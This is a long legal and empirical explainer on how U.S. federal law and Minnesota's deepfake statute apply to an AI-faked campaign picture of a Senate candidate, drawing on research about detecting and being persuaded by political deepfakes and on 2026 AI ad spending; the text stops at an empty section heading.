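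President Trump chose two Republicans for the vacancies in February 2026, but a Senate committee did not advance their nominations until December 1, when more than 300 cases were waiting, Greenwood (2026) reported in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, reported that the full Senate was due to vote on December 7. Nearly a third of the waiting cases were close to the five-year limit for civil penalties. That limit would not expire until 2031 for a case about the Schwarze message, so a commission with a quorum could still take it up if it found a federal violation to investigate.

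### Which texts must say who paid for them

The most likely federal violation would be a missing "paid for by" notice. Whether a text needs one depends on who sends it. Political committees, which include campaigns, parties and super PACs, must put a notice on any general public political advertising. Other people and groups need one only if the message expressly urges a candidate's election or defeat, or asks for contributions. A private citizen could text "Look who Schwarze's friends are" above the picture without a notice, while a super PAC sending the same words would generally need one. The super PAC would also have to say that no candidate had authorized the message and give a street address, phone number or web address.

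A text to convention delegates might count as advertising to the general public under FEC rules, which use a threshold of 500 similar letters or phone calls within 30 days. A text to all of the roughly 2,000 Republican delegates would pass that threshold if the agency counted texts the same way.

The FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2002-09* (2002) describes an old exemption for texts. A company, Target Wireless, wanted to send sports scores and news to mobile phones with short political ads attached. Messages could hold only 160 characters, and one sample notice, for a fishermen's union PAC, used 98 of them. The FEC agreed that these ads were like bumper stickers and pens, which are too small to need a notice. It also warned that the conclusion would not hold if the material facts changed.

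Text messages have changed a good deal since 2002, and one that can carry a picture of two politicians also has room for a line of text underneath. The commissioners never settled how broadly the exemption applies, and they later split three to three over small ads on mobile phones. Still, a sender relying on the 2002 opinion for a picture message in 2026 would be taking a risk.

FOX 9 did not report whether the Schwarze message carried a notice. A truthful one would have saved Schwarze from having to trace the phone number. Recipients also want to know who is texting them. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) quotes a Cleveland woman who was getting up to five political texts a day and said "you really can't tell who they're coming from." But a notice identifies only the sponsor, so a super PAC could put its name under a perfect forgery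 and still comply with this rule.

### Consent and automated sending

The FCC's rules concern how texts are sent. Political texts are exempt from the National Do Not Call Registry, but according to the FCC, a campaign needs the recipient's prior consent if it uses an autodialer. It doesn't need consent for texts sent manually. Recipients can withdraw consent by replying "stop".

The consent rule for autodialed texts probably doesn't cover many campaign messages. The FCC's *P2P Alliance Petition for Clarification* (2020) notes that the federal statute defines an autodialer as equipment that can store or produce numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and dial them. The Supreme Court read that definition narrowly in 2021. A campaign texting a list of known delegates doesn't need to generate numbers at random, so its software probably doesn't qualify. Many campaigns also use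 peer-to-peer platforms, where a person sends each message, and the FCC's 2020 ruling excluded such texting from the autodialer rule. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told Javaid that a human writes and sends the first text in almost all cases, even when an AI system handles the replies.

Texting a photograph by autodialer without consent breaks the rule, and texting it by hand does not, whether the photograph is genuine or fabricated.

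The FCC has come closer to regulating fakes in voice calls. After the false Biden calls in New Hampshire, it ruled that an AI-generated voice is an "artificial" voice under the same statute, so automated calls to mobile phones need the recipient's consent if they use one. It also fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the calls, $6 million for disguising the caller's number. The ban on disguising a number with intent to defraud or cause harm also covers texts. It could apply to the Schwarze message if the sender used a false number, but there is no evidence of that, and the violation would not depend on the picture.

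### Why stations must carry a candidate's fake

A federal rule protects some deceptive ads on broadcast stations. Section 315 of the Communications Act forbids stations to censor what a legally qualified candidate broadcasts, and another section requires commercial stations to give federal candidates reasonable access to airtime. Without the ban on censorship, a station owner could sell time to every candidate and then cut the best lines from the ads of candidates he disliked.

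In 1959, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that WDAY, a station in Fargo, was immune from a libel suit over a candidate's broadcast. The candidate, who was running in North Dakota's 1956 Senate race, had used time on the station to accuse a farmers' organization of communism, and the organization sued the station. The Court reasoned that it would be unfair to hold a station liable for words that federal law forbade it to remove.

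Minnesota's 2024 exemption for broadcasters and cable systems follows the same reasoning. Even without the exemption, a court would probably have protected a station that carried a candidate's deepfake, as the Supreme Court protected WDAY, but the candidate who made it gets no such protection.

A super PAC has no right to a station's airtime because it is not a candidate, so the station may reject its ad or demand changes. The station is therefore responsible for what it airs. The stations that ran North Star Dawn's ad about Peggy Flanagan could have refused the disputed picture, and Minnesota's exemption would not have covered them if the law had applied that week. Stations carrying Brad Finstad's own ad about Jake Johnson had to run it unchanged because Finstad is a candidate, and the exemption would have covered them.

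Section 315 also gives candidates favorable ad prices, and by late 2026 there was pressure to extend them to others. In *One ad, one price. Congress should say so*, Rogers (2026) argued that parties and candidates should pay equal rates, but that Congress, not the FCC, should make the change.

The no-censorship rule does not extend to text messages, so a texting company may turn down a candidate's fake picture.

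### Does federal campaign law override Minnesota's?

Because Schwarze was running for federal office, a defendant could also argue that federal law preempts, or displaces, Minnesota's law. The Federal Election Campaign Act, as reproduced by LegalFix, states that it preempts "any provision of State law with respect to election to Federal office". Read literally, this clause would prevent Minnesota from applying section 609.771 to a message about a Senate candidate.

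An FEC regulation is much narrower. According to FindLaw's *Effect on State law*, federal law displaces state law on the organization and registration of political committees, the disclosure of their receipts and spending, and limits on contributions and expenditures. The regulation leaves other matters to the states, including voter registration, the dates of elections and the prohibition of "false registration, voting fraud, theft of ballots, and similar offenses". A deepfake law is plainly outside the three displaced areas, which all concern political committees and their money. It is less clear whether a deepfake counts as one of the "similar offenses" left to the states.

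The clause dates from the Watergate-era reforms. Levor (2017), in *The Failures of Federal Campaign Finance Preemption*, writes that earlier federal laws expressly let states regulate federal elections as long as their rules did not conflict with federal ones. After the abuses of the 1972 campaign, Congress created a "sprawling preemption regime" over campaign money.

Two Minnesota cases show when federal law displaces state election rules. The FEC's *Weber v. Heaney* summarizes a 1993 ruling against a state law that rewarded congressional candidates for accepting spending limits, partly by refunding up to $50 to their contributors. Candidates who accepted the limit and then exceeded it faced penalties of up to four times the excess. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, held that federal law displaced the whole scheme because spending limits fell within the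 area reserved for federal law.

Thirty years later, the state won against WinRed, which processes donations to Republican candidates. WinRed had drawn complaints about pre-checked boxes that signed donors up for repeated payments. When Attorney General Keith Ellison investigated under Minnesota's consumer protection law, WinRed argued that only federal law governed its fundraising. The Eighth Circuit rejected that argument in *WinRed v. Ellison* (2023) and counted deceptive practices among the "similar offenses" that states may punish.

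The court relied on a 1981 FEC opinion that a city could apply its littering ordinance to political flyers, although it could not require campaigns to print a warning against littering on them. The judges reasoned that if littering was similar enough to voting fraud, deception was even more similar. They added that WinRed's broad reading would let a committee demand donations at gunpoint, since federal campaign law doesn't prohibit assault.

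Minnesota could use most of this reasoning to defend section 609.771. The section punishes deception, and federal law doesn't require anyone to circulate a deepfake. It also doesn't require a label, which matters because the Eighth Circuit distinguished bans on deceit from state rules that dictate disclaimers. The FEC seems comfortable with state action, since Lindenbaum and Broussard's statement cited Texas's deepfake ban as an example of how states "continue to lead the way". But praise from two commissioners is not a ruling on preemption.

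A defendant would reply that consumer protection law applies to every business, while section 609.771 exists to regulate election speech, so it comes closer to the words "with respect to election to Federal office" than the consumer protection law in WinRed's case. The defendant could add that the FEC had found no federal rule against the recurring donations at issue there, whereas Congress has legislated on campaign deception through the fraudulent misrepresentation ban and may have meant to leave other deception about federal candidates alone. This is a respectable argument, but the Eighth Circuit refused to treat Congress's silence as permission. It quoted a 1988 opinion by Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then an appeals judge, that reached the same conclusion about false claims in fundraising.

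Minnesota has the stronger argument, at least before federal judges in the state, who must follow the Eighth Circuit. No court appears to have decided whether federal campaign law preempts a deepfake law. According to WashU Law's *Political Media*, a judge struck down California's deepfake law, AB 2655, in August 2025 under a different federal statute, Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for users' posts. That ruling is on appeal, according to Holtzman Vogel's *Don't California My Arizona*. X Corp. has brought a similar claim against Minnesota's law, but a win on that ground would not help someone who texted his own fabricated picture.

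### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle much of this by passing a deepfake law. The main proposal, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, comes from Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and a bipartisan group of colleagues. It would ban knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated media about federal candidates to influence an election or raise money, and would let the candidates sue. Unlike section 609.771, it would apply all year, so it would cover a fake sent in early June. It also differs in covering only AI-generated media, so it might miss a fake made by hand in a photo editor. A companion bill would require labels on political ads with AI-generated content.

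The Senate Rules Committee approved both bills in 2024, but neither became law before that Congress ended. Klobuchar reintroduced the prohibition in 2025. Walker found in October 2026 that Congress had still set no federal standard.

Other politicians in Washington want to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. In an executive order that December, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told his advisers to draft legislation overriding them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress does not appear to have passed an override by early December 2026. In *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (June 2026), the law firm Wiley was still warning political advertisers about a "litany of new laws" in the states.

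A future federal override of state AI laws might not apply to section 609.771, because Minnesota could argue that a law covering fakes made by any technical means is not an AI law.

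## Do AI-made campaign images deceive voters or change votes?

A convincing fake picture can fool many of the people who see it, but experiments give little reason to think it changes opinions of a candidate more than an ordinary false claim or attack ad does. AI labels make viewers suspicious, mostly of whoever made the ad, but there is less evidence that the labels correct a false impression.

Nobody appears to have measured the effect of the Schwarze picture. The general research is still relevant to Minnesota's law because the realism test depends on what a reasonable person would believe, and because the state submitted an expert's declaration on the harms of deepfakes in *Kohls v. Ellison*, the federal challenge to the law.

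### Can people recognize a fabricated picture?

Four tests published in 2025 and 2026 produced very different scores. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 287,000 answers from the "Real or Not Quiz", an online game run by Microsoft researchers in which players judged real photographs and pictures that AI had generated or modified. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) gives the full results of a larger experiment by Matthew Groh and his team at Northwestern University. Kellogg Insight's *Are we any good at spotting AI fakes?* describes that experiment for general readers.

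The other two tests were smaller. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used 120 deliberately difficult pictures. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) tested adults on pictures of single faces. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) later tested AI models on the same faces.

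| Test | Participants | Source of the fakes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roca and colleagues | More than 12,500 | Several generators, including Midjourney and DALL-E 3 | 62% |
| *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* | More than 50,000 | Diffusion models, the technology behind most image generators | 76% for fakes, 74% for real photographs |
| Pavão | 165 | Midjourney | 54% |
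| Kim and colleagues | 1,667 | ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 | 85% |

Pavão's volunteers did barely better than guessing, which would score about 50 percent. They took 7.3 seconds on average to answer, and those who repeated the test hardly improved.

The scores differ largely because some fakes are easier to spot than others. In the Northwestern experiment, viewers caught the most convincing fake 32 percent of the time and the least convincing one 99 percent. Overly smooth skin and extra fingers gave many fakes away, and 95 percent of viewers recognized one posed group picture as AI-generated. An average score is therefore a poor guide to how many people a particular picture would fool. Nearly everyone may have seen through the Schwarze picture if it was as crude as the legislators suggested, but a large minority may have thought it was real if it was just a bit glossy.

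Roca and colleagues found that Midjourney and DALL-E 3 tended to produce pictures that looked like studio work, which players learned to distrust. Fakes that resembled amateur snapshots fooled players more often. Some of these came from an older type of generator, and others from inpainting, which replaces one part of a real photograph with generated material. A sender could use inpainting to put Haley's face on whoever was standing beside Schwarze in a real campaign snapshot.

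Images from newer generators seem harder to detect, at least when other things are equal. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), which concerns fake legal evidence, cites a 2025 experiment by Högemann and colleagues in which people were substantially worse at detecting AI-made images of everyday scenes, such as landscapes and interiors, when the images came from more advanced models. In the portrait test, people caught 88.9 percent of the Imagen 3 faces but only 80.4 percent of the ChatGPT-4o faces. Both sets of faces date from July 2025, and someone making a campaign picture the following April could have used a better generator.

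Kim and colleagues suggest that people may also be learning the signs of AI as they see more of it. Their volunteers' high score is weak evidence for this, because the test was easy in other ways. Each person saw one clear face at a time, after four practice pictures with feedback, and knew that some of the faces were fake. Someone who gets a campaign text has none of that help. If 2,000 delegates had received a picture as convincing as the ChatGPT-4o faces and judged it as well as these volunteers did, about 400 would still have thought it was real.

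Delegates might well have done worse, because party activists are often older than the general public. Accuracy in the portrait test dropped from 88.5 percent among people in their 20s to 65.9 percent among people in their 60s.

Sending a picture also destroys some of the evidence that it is fake. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) compared original images with copies that had been sent through online services or redigitized. The AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet detected 85 percent of the fakes in their original form, 71 percent after online transmission and 62 percent after redigitizing. A picture compressed for a text message has probably lost some of this evidence too.

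A suspicious delegate could ask a chatbot, but accuracy varies widely between models. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8 percent on the portrait test, better than adults in their 20s. Claude Fable 5 identified every fake but also labeled nearly a quarter of the real photographs AI-generated. Claude Opus 4.8 mislabeled about two-thirds of the real photographs, while Llama 4 Maverick missed more than nine in ten of the ChatGPT-4o faces. The best models tested in June, closer to the date of the Schwarze message, only matched adults in their 20s and 30s.

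Asking other people may work better than judging alone. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) examined a Reddit group whose members work out together whether something is real. Convention delegates also talk to one another, and in the Schwarze case a former state senator and a city council member soon raised concerns publicly. Their posts may not have reached the people who had received the text.

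### Does a fake change opinions?

The most useful experiments compare a political deepfake with the same false claim in another form. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025), Barari, Lucas and Munger worked with industry partners and a professional actor to create deepfake videos of a politician in invented scandals. They showed the videos to some people and gave others the same false claims as text or audio.

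The deepfake videos deceived more than 40 percent of a representative sample, according to *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, an account from Lucas's university, WashU. Fake text headlines and audio recordings deceived people about as often. The videos also made viewers feel more negative toward the politician, about as much as other fake news and negative campaign ads did.

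So a deepfake can do harm, but most of the harm seems to come from the accusation rather than the technology. On this evidence, a text with a convincing false sentence about Schwarze and Haley might have hurt him as much as a convincing fake picture. A text truthfully saying that he had donated to her campaign might have hurt him as much too.

Barari and colleagues tested video, audio and text but not still pictures, which is an important gap in that comparison. A still picture might persuade less than a video because it lacks a voice and movement, but a recipient can take it in at a glance, without pressing play. The tests of still pictures described above measured only whether people could recognize a fake, not what they thought of the person in it afterward.

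The Express Tribune (2026) reported that strategists and experts considered the new ads effective, and it cited a 2025 study in the *Journal of Creative Communications* in which people struggled to identify deepfake videos and the misinformation affected their opinions. This is compatible with the findings of Barari and colleagues, because an ad can change opinions without being more persuasive than an older kind of ad. Strategists also have a commercial reason to praise the ads they sell.

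Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that AI ads can be effective even when viewers know they are fake, as Walker reported. A delegate who laughed at a cartoonish picture of Schwarze with Haley would still have briefly thought about the two of them together. If O'Connor is right, a picture too crude to violate section 609.771 might influence the delegates nearly as much as one that does violate it. Her remark is an expert's judgment, though, and doesn't include an estimate of how large the effect is.

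Research suggests that people overestimate how much political ads and online misinformation persuade, according to a literature review by the Social Science Research Council. The review found that ads probably affect turnout and fundraising more than opinions, and that they probably have the most impact in smaller races, where voters know less about the candidates and see less advertising. A Senate race is not small, but the endorsement contest was, and Schwarze was a newcomer.

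In *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) wrote that AI did not have the catastrophic effect on the 2024 election that many people had predicted. They added that researchers lacked comprehensive data on how campaigns had used AI, so a smaller effect could have gone unnoticed.

Results in individual races are no better evidence. Schwarze won his party's endorsement six weeks after the message became public, and Flanagan won her primary and the Senate seat after North Star Dawn's ad. But either candidate might have won by more without the attack, or gained some sympathy because of it.

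### Are party delegates different?

Convention delegates differ from typical survey participants in ways that could make a fake more or less effective. Barari and colleagues found that people with more political knowledge and digital skill were less likely to believe false material, and that this knowledge and skill helped more than a short warning did. Delegates follow politics closely, and some had probably met Schwarze or heard him speak.

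But knowledge can also make a fake more believable. A delegate who knew about Schwarze's donation had more reason to believe the picture than one who did not.

Delegates also care more than most voters, which usually makes people harder to persuade. But in a general election, most partisans will vote for their party's candidate whatever an ad claims, while the delegates in Duluth were choosing among six Republicans, so party loyalty could not settle their choice. For delegates who liked several candidates, doubt about one man's loyalty to Trump might have been enough to make them prefer another.

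Survey experiments usually measure opinions soon after people see something, but the delegates voted about six weeks after the news report. That was long enough for them to forget the picture, hear it debunked or receive it again from somebody else. No one has published data on how many delegates opened the picture.

Even a small effect could have changed the result. Schwarze finished between two and three points above the 60 percent he needed, a margin of about 40 to 60 votes if 2,000 delegates took part. Under the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need roughly 10,000 people in each of two groups to detect a two-point shift reliably, so even a perfect experiment on every delegate would have been too small.

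### Do labels help?

In an experiment from New York University's Center on Technology Policy, Scott Babwah Brennen and his colleagues showed more than 1,000 people political ads from fictional candidates, some with an AI disclaimer and some without. Participants found candidates less trustworthy and less appealing when their ads carried a disclaimer, according to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*, which summarized a Washington Post report.

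In attack ads, the AI disclaimer hurt the attacker more than the target. Brennen said participants rated the attacked candidate as "more trustworthy, more appealing" than the one who made the ad. "We saw AI labels hurt candidates that use generative AI," he told Marketplace in *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024).

This gives a campaign a good reason to leave the label off. That reason would have mattered less to the sender of the Schwarze message if the text was anonymous, since recipients cannot lose trust in a sender they cannot identify. But they might have blamed Tafoya or another rival who had nothing to do with it.

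A label can also cast doubt on honest material. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants added AI disclaimers to several videos, only some of which contained AI. Viewers became more distrustful of the message even when the disclaimer was false, Campaigns & Elections reported in *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. Consultants have an interest in showing that disclosure laws have drawbacks, but the result is consistent with the New York University team's findings. People seem to treat the label as a warning about the whole ad rather than as information about how one picture was made.

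Participants from both parties in the New York University experiment still preferred a disclaimer whenever an ad used AI, even for something harmless.

Neither experiment shows whether a label removes the false belief. A viewer can think less of the attacker and still vaguely believe the target did something wrong. Fictional candidates make this harder to study because participants have no prior opinion of them and no past donation or quarrel to remember.

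An older experiment, described in Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*, came closer to answering the question. Researchers used a well-known BuzzFeed video in which a fake Barack Obama insults Donald Trump. Two groups saw clips that didn't reveal the video was fake, and a third saw the whole video, which explains that it is a deepfake. About the same proportion of each group believed Obama had said the words, but the explanation left people less uncertain about what they had seen. Obama is far more familiar than Schwarze, so viewers had a better idea of how he normally talks.

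The Social Science Research Council's review also concluded that disclaimers and watermarks were unlikely to reduce the risks much. A label does little to calm the political argument either. In August 2026, Representative Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin used the AI tool Grok to make a video of a woman who strongly resembled his opponent, Rebecca Cooke, ordering "peasants" to vote for her. *AI Deepfakes Hit Wisconsin's Most Competitive Congressional Race* (van Wagtendonk, 2026) reports that his campaign called the video satire and said an AI disclaimer appeared directly below it. Cooke still called it deception and said it should be illegal.

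### How much did campaigns use AI in 2026?

Spending on AI-generated campaign ads rose sharply between the 2024 and 2026 elections. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political ads, found less than $50,000 of it in the 2024 campaigns. Its report *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) identified at least $19.7 million for the new cycle by late May 2026. The total reached just under $80 million in early September and more than $137 million, across 220 ads, by October 11. After the election, Deck (2026) cited a figure of $187 million from the journalism institute Poynter in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

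These totals include more than deepfakes. In *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, Rogelberg (2026) explained that the uses ranged from a generic handshake, in place of stock footage, to the likeness of a real candidate. One ad from Texas Republican Ken Paxton showed an AI version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon.

The totals also miss a good deal. The project's staff find AI ads through news reports, disclaimers and their own checks for AI visuals, so they can miss a skillful fake that nobody reports. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) covers broadcast television, streaming television and digital ads, but not text messages, so it would not include the Schwarze message. Nobody seems to know how many similar texts campaigns sent.

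In September, 69 percent of the identified ads had no AI disclaimer, and by October the share was over 70 percent. The true share is probably higher, because searching for disclaimers turns up the ads that have them.

Republican campaigns and allied groups accounted for 81 percent of the AI ads in the October count and 88 percent of the spending on them. Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, told Rogelberg that Republican voters were more likely to tolerate AI ads because Trump and other party leaders had promoted the technology. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes a survey in which 20 percent of Republican consultants thought it ethical to produce an entire ad with AI and not disclose it, compared with 11 percent of Democratic consultants.

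Cost is another reason. Republicans said AI ads were cheaper and easier to make than traditional commercials, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), published two days before FOX 9's story on Schwarze. Some operatives warned that deepfakes could backfire because most voters can now tell what is real. The recognition tests support that claim for crude fakes but not for convincing ones.

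The picture of Schwarze with Haley was an early example of a technique that became common: showing a candidate beside a polarizing politician. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times passage that described Republicans using AI to show opponents with Democrats such as Hillary Clinton and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Finstad's ad did the same with Johnson and Walz. The Schwarze message used the technique within the Republican Party, where Haley was the polarizing figure.

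A large audience does not prove that AI-made ads deceived voters or changed votes. PolitiFact reported that AI ads from the group Citizens for Sanity had received about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by late June. An impression is one appearance on a screen, so one person can account for many, including some they scrolled past.

### Do the fakes damage trust?

The better-supported worry is that deepfakes leave people unsure what to believe. In the Obama experiment, the unexplained clips caused uncertainty, which was associated with lower trust in news on social media.

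Ridout expects something similar from campaign ads. He worries that some voters will conclude, "I don't know what to believe anymore," and stop believing anything, which would make it hard to vote based on facts. Peter Loge, who directs a project on political ethics at George Washington University, told van Wagtendonk that deepfakes train voters to distrust everything they see. These predictions are reasonable, but no published measurement appears to show that the ads of 2026 lowered Americans' trust. Trust in government and the news media was already falling, so any separate effect of AI would be hard to isolate.

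General suspicion can help politicians gain support by falsely claiming that evidence of a real scandal is fake, which researchers call the "liar's dividend." Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, found evidence of this across several studies and in both parties. The tactic worked less well against video than against written reports, but the studies were done before AI video became common in campaigns.

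If a real photograph of Schwarze with Haley had appeared after the April message, he could have dismissed it as another fake, and many delegates might have believed him. In the Northwestern experiment, only 28 percent of viewers judged one authentic photograph to be real.

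## Does the law violate the First Amendment?

No court has decided whether section 609.771 violates the First Amendment. Two federal lawsuits have raised the question since 2024, but judges have so far ruled only on who may sue and whether to block the law in the meantime. Prosecutors could therefore have enforced it throughout the 2026 campaign. The state will have a hard time defending the law if a judge decides the question. The Eighth Circuit has twice ruled against Minnesota laws on false political speech, most recently in August 2026.

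### Why false political speech has protection

The First Amendment limits state governments as well as Congress, and it has no general exception for lies. The leading case is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely told a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor. The government prosecuted him under the Stolen Valor Act, a federal law that made it a crime to lie about military decorations. The Supreme Court struck down the law 6–3.

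The six justices in the majority split over the reasoning. Four applied a very demanding test, and the other two weighed the harm of the lie against the harm of the restriction. But all six rejected the idea that a statement loses protection merely because it is false. The government may still punish lies, such as fraud and defamation, that cause what the four called a "legally cognizable harm".

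Two years later, in *281 Care Committee v. Arneson*, the Eighth Circuit applied *Alvarez* to an older Minnesota law that made it a crime to spread knowingly false campaign material about a ballot question. The court struck down the ban, holding that strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, applies to any regulation of false political speech. It thought that opponents could answer a false claim themselves. It was also troubled that almost anyone could file a complaint, which let campaigns use the law to tie up their rivals just before a vote.

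The state lost again on August 20, 2026, in a case about a ban on knowingly false information meant to keep people from voting. The ban applied during the 60 days before an election. The Minnesota Voters Alliance wanted to keep arguing that felons on supervised release cannot vote under the state constitution, although a state statute lets them. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*, Judge Stras (2026) wrote for three judges who ordered a preliminary injunction protecting the group and its members.

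Minnesota had argued that false statements about voting rules have no constitutional protection because they resemble fraud. Stras answered that fraud requires a victim who relied on the lie, while Minnesota's law against these statements applied whether or not anyone acted on them. Section 609.771 doesn't require reliance either. A prosecutor would have to show that a reasonable person would believe the Schwarze picture, but not that any delegate believed it or changed a vote because of it.

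The state could try to distinguish the August ruling by pointing out that the Alliance was expressing a debatable legal opinion, while whether Schwarze ever posed with Haley is a question of fact. That difference is real but may not help the state much, because whether Alvarez had won a medal was also a question of fact.

### What the state would have to prove

Strict scrutiny applies when a law regulates protected speech because of its content. Section 609.771 almost certainly does, since whether it covers a picture depends on whom the picture shows and what that person seems to be doing. The state would then have to prove that it has a compelling interest and that the law is narrowly tailored, meaning that no less restrictive measure would work and that the law covers neither too much speech nor too little.

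Minnesota can probably show a compelling interest. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge in the Eastern District of California struck down a similar state law but accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting fair elections from deepfakes, according to a summary of the ruling. Stras likewise allowed that protecting voters from confusion "may well be" compelling. Both laws failed because they were not narrowly tailored.

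Minnesota might avoid strict scrutiny if it could persuade a court to treat election deepfakes like defamation. This argument has some force because a deepfake shows a real person doing something he or she never did and, unlike a false claim about a ballot question, can damage that person's reputation. Since 2024, the law has also required knowledge or reckless disregard, much like the standard public officials must meet when they sue for libel.

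But section 609.771 covers much more than defamation, because a fake can violate it without damaging anyone's reputation. Standing beside a former ambassador is not disgraceful, so even a flawless picture of Schwarze with Haley would probably not be defamatory, though it might annoy the delegates. A court could uphold the law as applied to a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe and still hold that the First Amendment protects the Schwarze picture.

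The state could also argue that a deepfake is more than a false claim because it supplies forged evidence. The four justices in *Alvarez* saw no problem with laws against impersonating a government official. Faking a recording of a candidate's voice is arguably closer to impersonation than to lying about a medal. The comparison is weaker for a silent picture, and the Eighth Circuit does not appear to have considered the comparison in either case.

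### Is the law narrow enough?

The fullest case against the law comes from the lawyers for Christopher Kohls, a commentator, and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, who sued in 2024. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, a nonprofit law firm, represents them with the Upper Midwest Law Center. Its *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2024) called section 609.771 "even more sweeping and punitive" than California's law, which relied on civil lawsuits.

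#### Criminal penalties

The law's criminal penalties are a serious problem for the state. In the August ruling, Stras described criminal sanctions as one of the least tailored ways to regulate protected speech, because they deter the most speakers. Minnesota could reply that a first deepfake offense is usually a misdemeanor, while the law in the August case made a violation a gross misdemeanor. But the judges objected to criminal penalties in general, whatever the length of the sentence.

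For a state legislator such as Franson, losing her seat would be a heavier penalty than the fine. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute overstated the disqualification when it told the court that a convicted candidate could never run for state or local office again. The Eighth Circuit later described the disqualification as applying to future appointments. The forfeiture is still harsh, but a court that objected to it could strike it down and keep the rest of the law, since Minnesota law generally favors saving the valid parts of a statute.

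#### Parody and satire

The lawyers open their brief with an imaginary *Saturday Night Live* sketch and claim that making such a sketch with AI is now a crime in Minnesota. That is overstated, because viewers of a comedy show know they are watching comedy. The sketch would not meet the law's realism test, and neither would a video labeled as parody.

Deadpan satire without a label is at greater risk. The state can point to the intent requirement as a safeguard, but the law requires intent to injure a candidate or influence an election, not intent to deceive. Most political satirists want to hurt the politicians they mock. A satirist who expects everybody to get the joke could therefore meet the requirement, and would be guilty if a jury decided that a reasonable person would have missed the joke.

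Requiring intent to deceive would fix much of this. It would protect the satirist while still covering a consultant who wanted voters to mistake the picture for a news photograph. Without that requirement, the state has a harder time arguing that it chose the least restrictive law that would work.

#### Answering back

Courts usually prefer counterspeech, or answering false speech with true speech. The Eighth Circuit has called it the "tried and true buffer and elixir" in politics. In the August case, counterspeech seemed especially practical because the state had contact details for every felon under supervision and could have texted or emailed them about their rights.

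Minnesota responds that deepfakes are different because counterspeech is not enough against them. Attorney General Keith Ellison filed two expert declarations in the Kohls case, and both reached that conclusion. As Zack Stephenson told legislators in 2023, the argument is strongest when a fake appears just before people vote and the candidate has no time to respond.

The argument for the ban is much weaker for the Schwarze message. After the news report, Schwarze had about six weeks to tell some 2,000 delegates that the picture was fake, and a serious candidate would already have been trying to reach them. He could not force anyone to believe him, and he may not have known who had received the picture. Still, a judge would want to know why a 90-day criminal ban was necessary when the target had that long to reply. A ban limited to the last week or two would be easier to defend.

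#### Speech the law leaves out

A law is also less narrowly tailored when it leaves similar harms unregulated. Stras noted that Minnesota's voting law would have punished an advertisement telling felons they could not vote, but not one telling 16-year-olds that they could. Section 609.771 has comparable gaps. It did not apply in early June 2026, when North Star Dawn's picture of Peggy Flanagan was on television, and it never applies to a lie told in words. Since written lies can deceive people about as often as deepfake videos, a challenger could ask why the law criminalizes only the videos.

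The state has a reasonable answer about the dates, since a shorter period restricts less speech. The Supreme Court accepted a similar point in *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), when it upheld a ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money and said a state does not have to address every aspect of a problem at once. Its answer about words is more awkward, because Minnesota cannot easily extend the ban to written lies after *281 Care Committee*.

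#### Consent and viewpoint

One of the plaintiffs' weaker arguments seems to be that the law favors one viewpoint because it applies only when the depicted person has not consented. Candidates will almost never consent to a hostile fake but will readily consent to a flattering one, so in practice the law mostly restricts critics. But it also covers flattering fakes that the subject did not approve, such as an invented endorsement, and it treats both parties alike. The consent rule also clearly serves a purpose unrelated to viewpoint, since it lets people decide which words and actions others may attribute to them.

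#### Vagueness

The complaint that nobody can tell what counts as "realistic" also became weaker in August, when Stras rejected the Alliance's argument that words such as "impede" and "interfere" are too vague for a law with criminal penalties. He reasoned that ordinary people understand these words and that a few hard cases do not make a law unconstitutional. The glossy version of the Schwarze picture would be a hard case, but a pen-and-ink cartoon or a perfect forgery would be easy to classify.

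#### Orders that stop speech in advance

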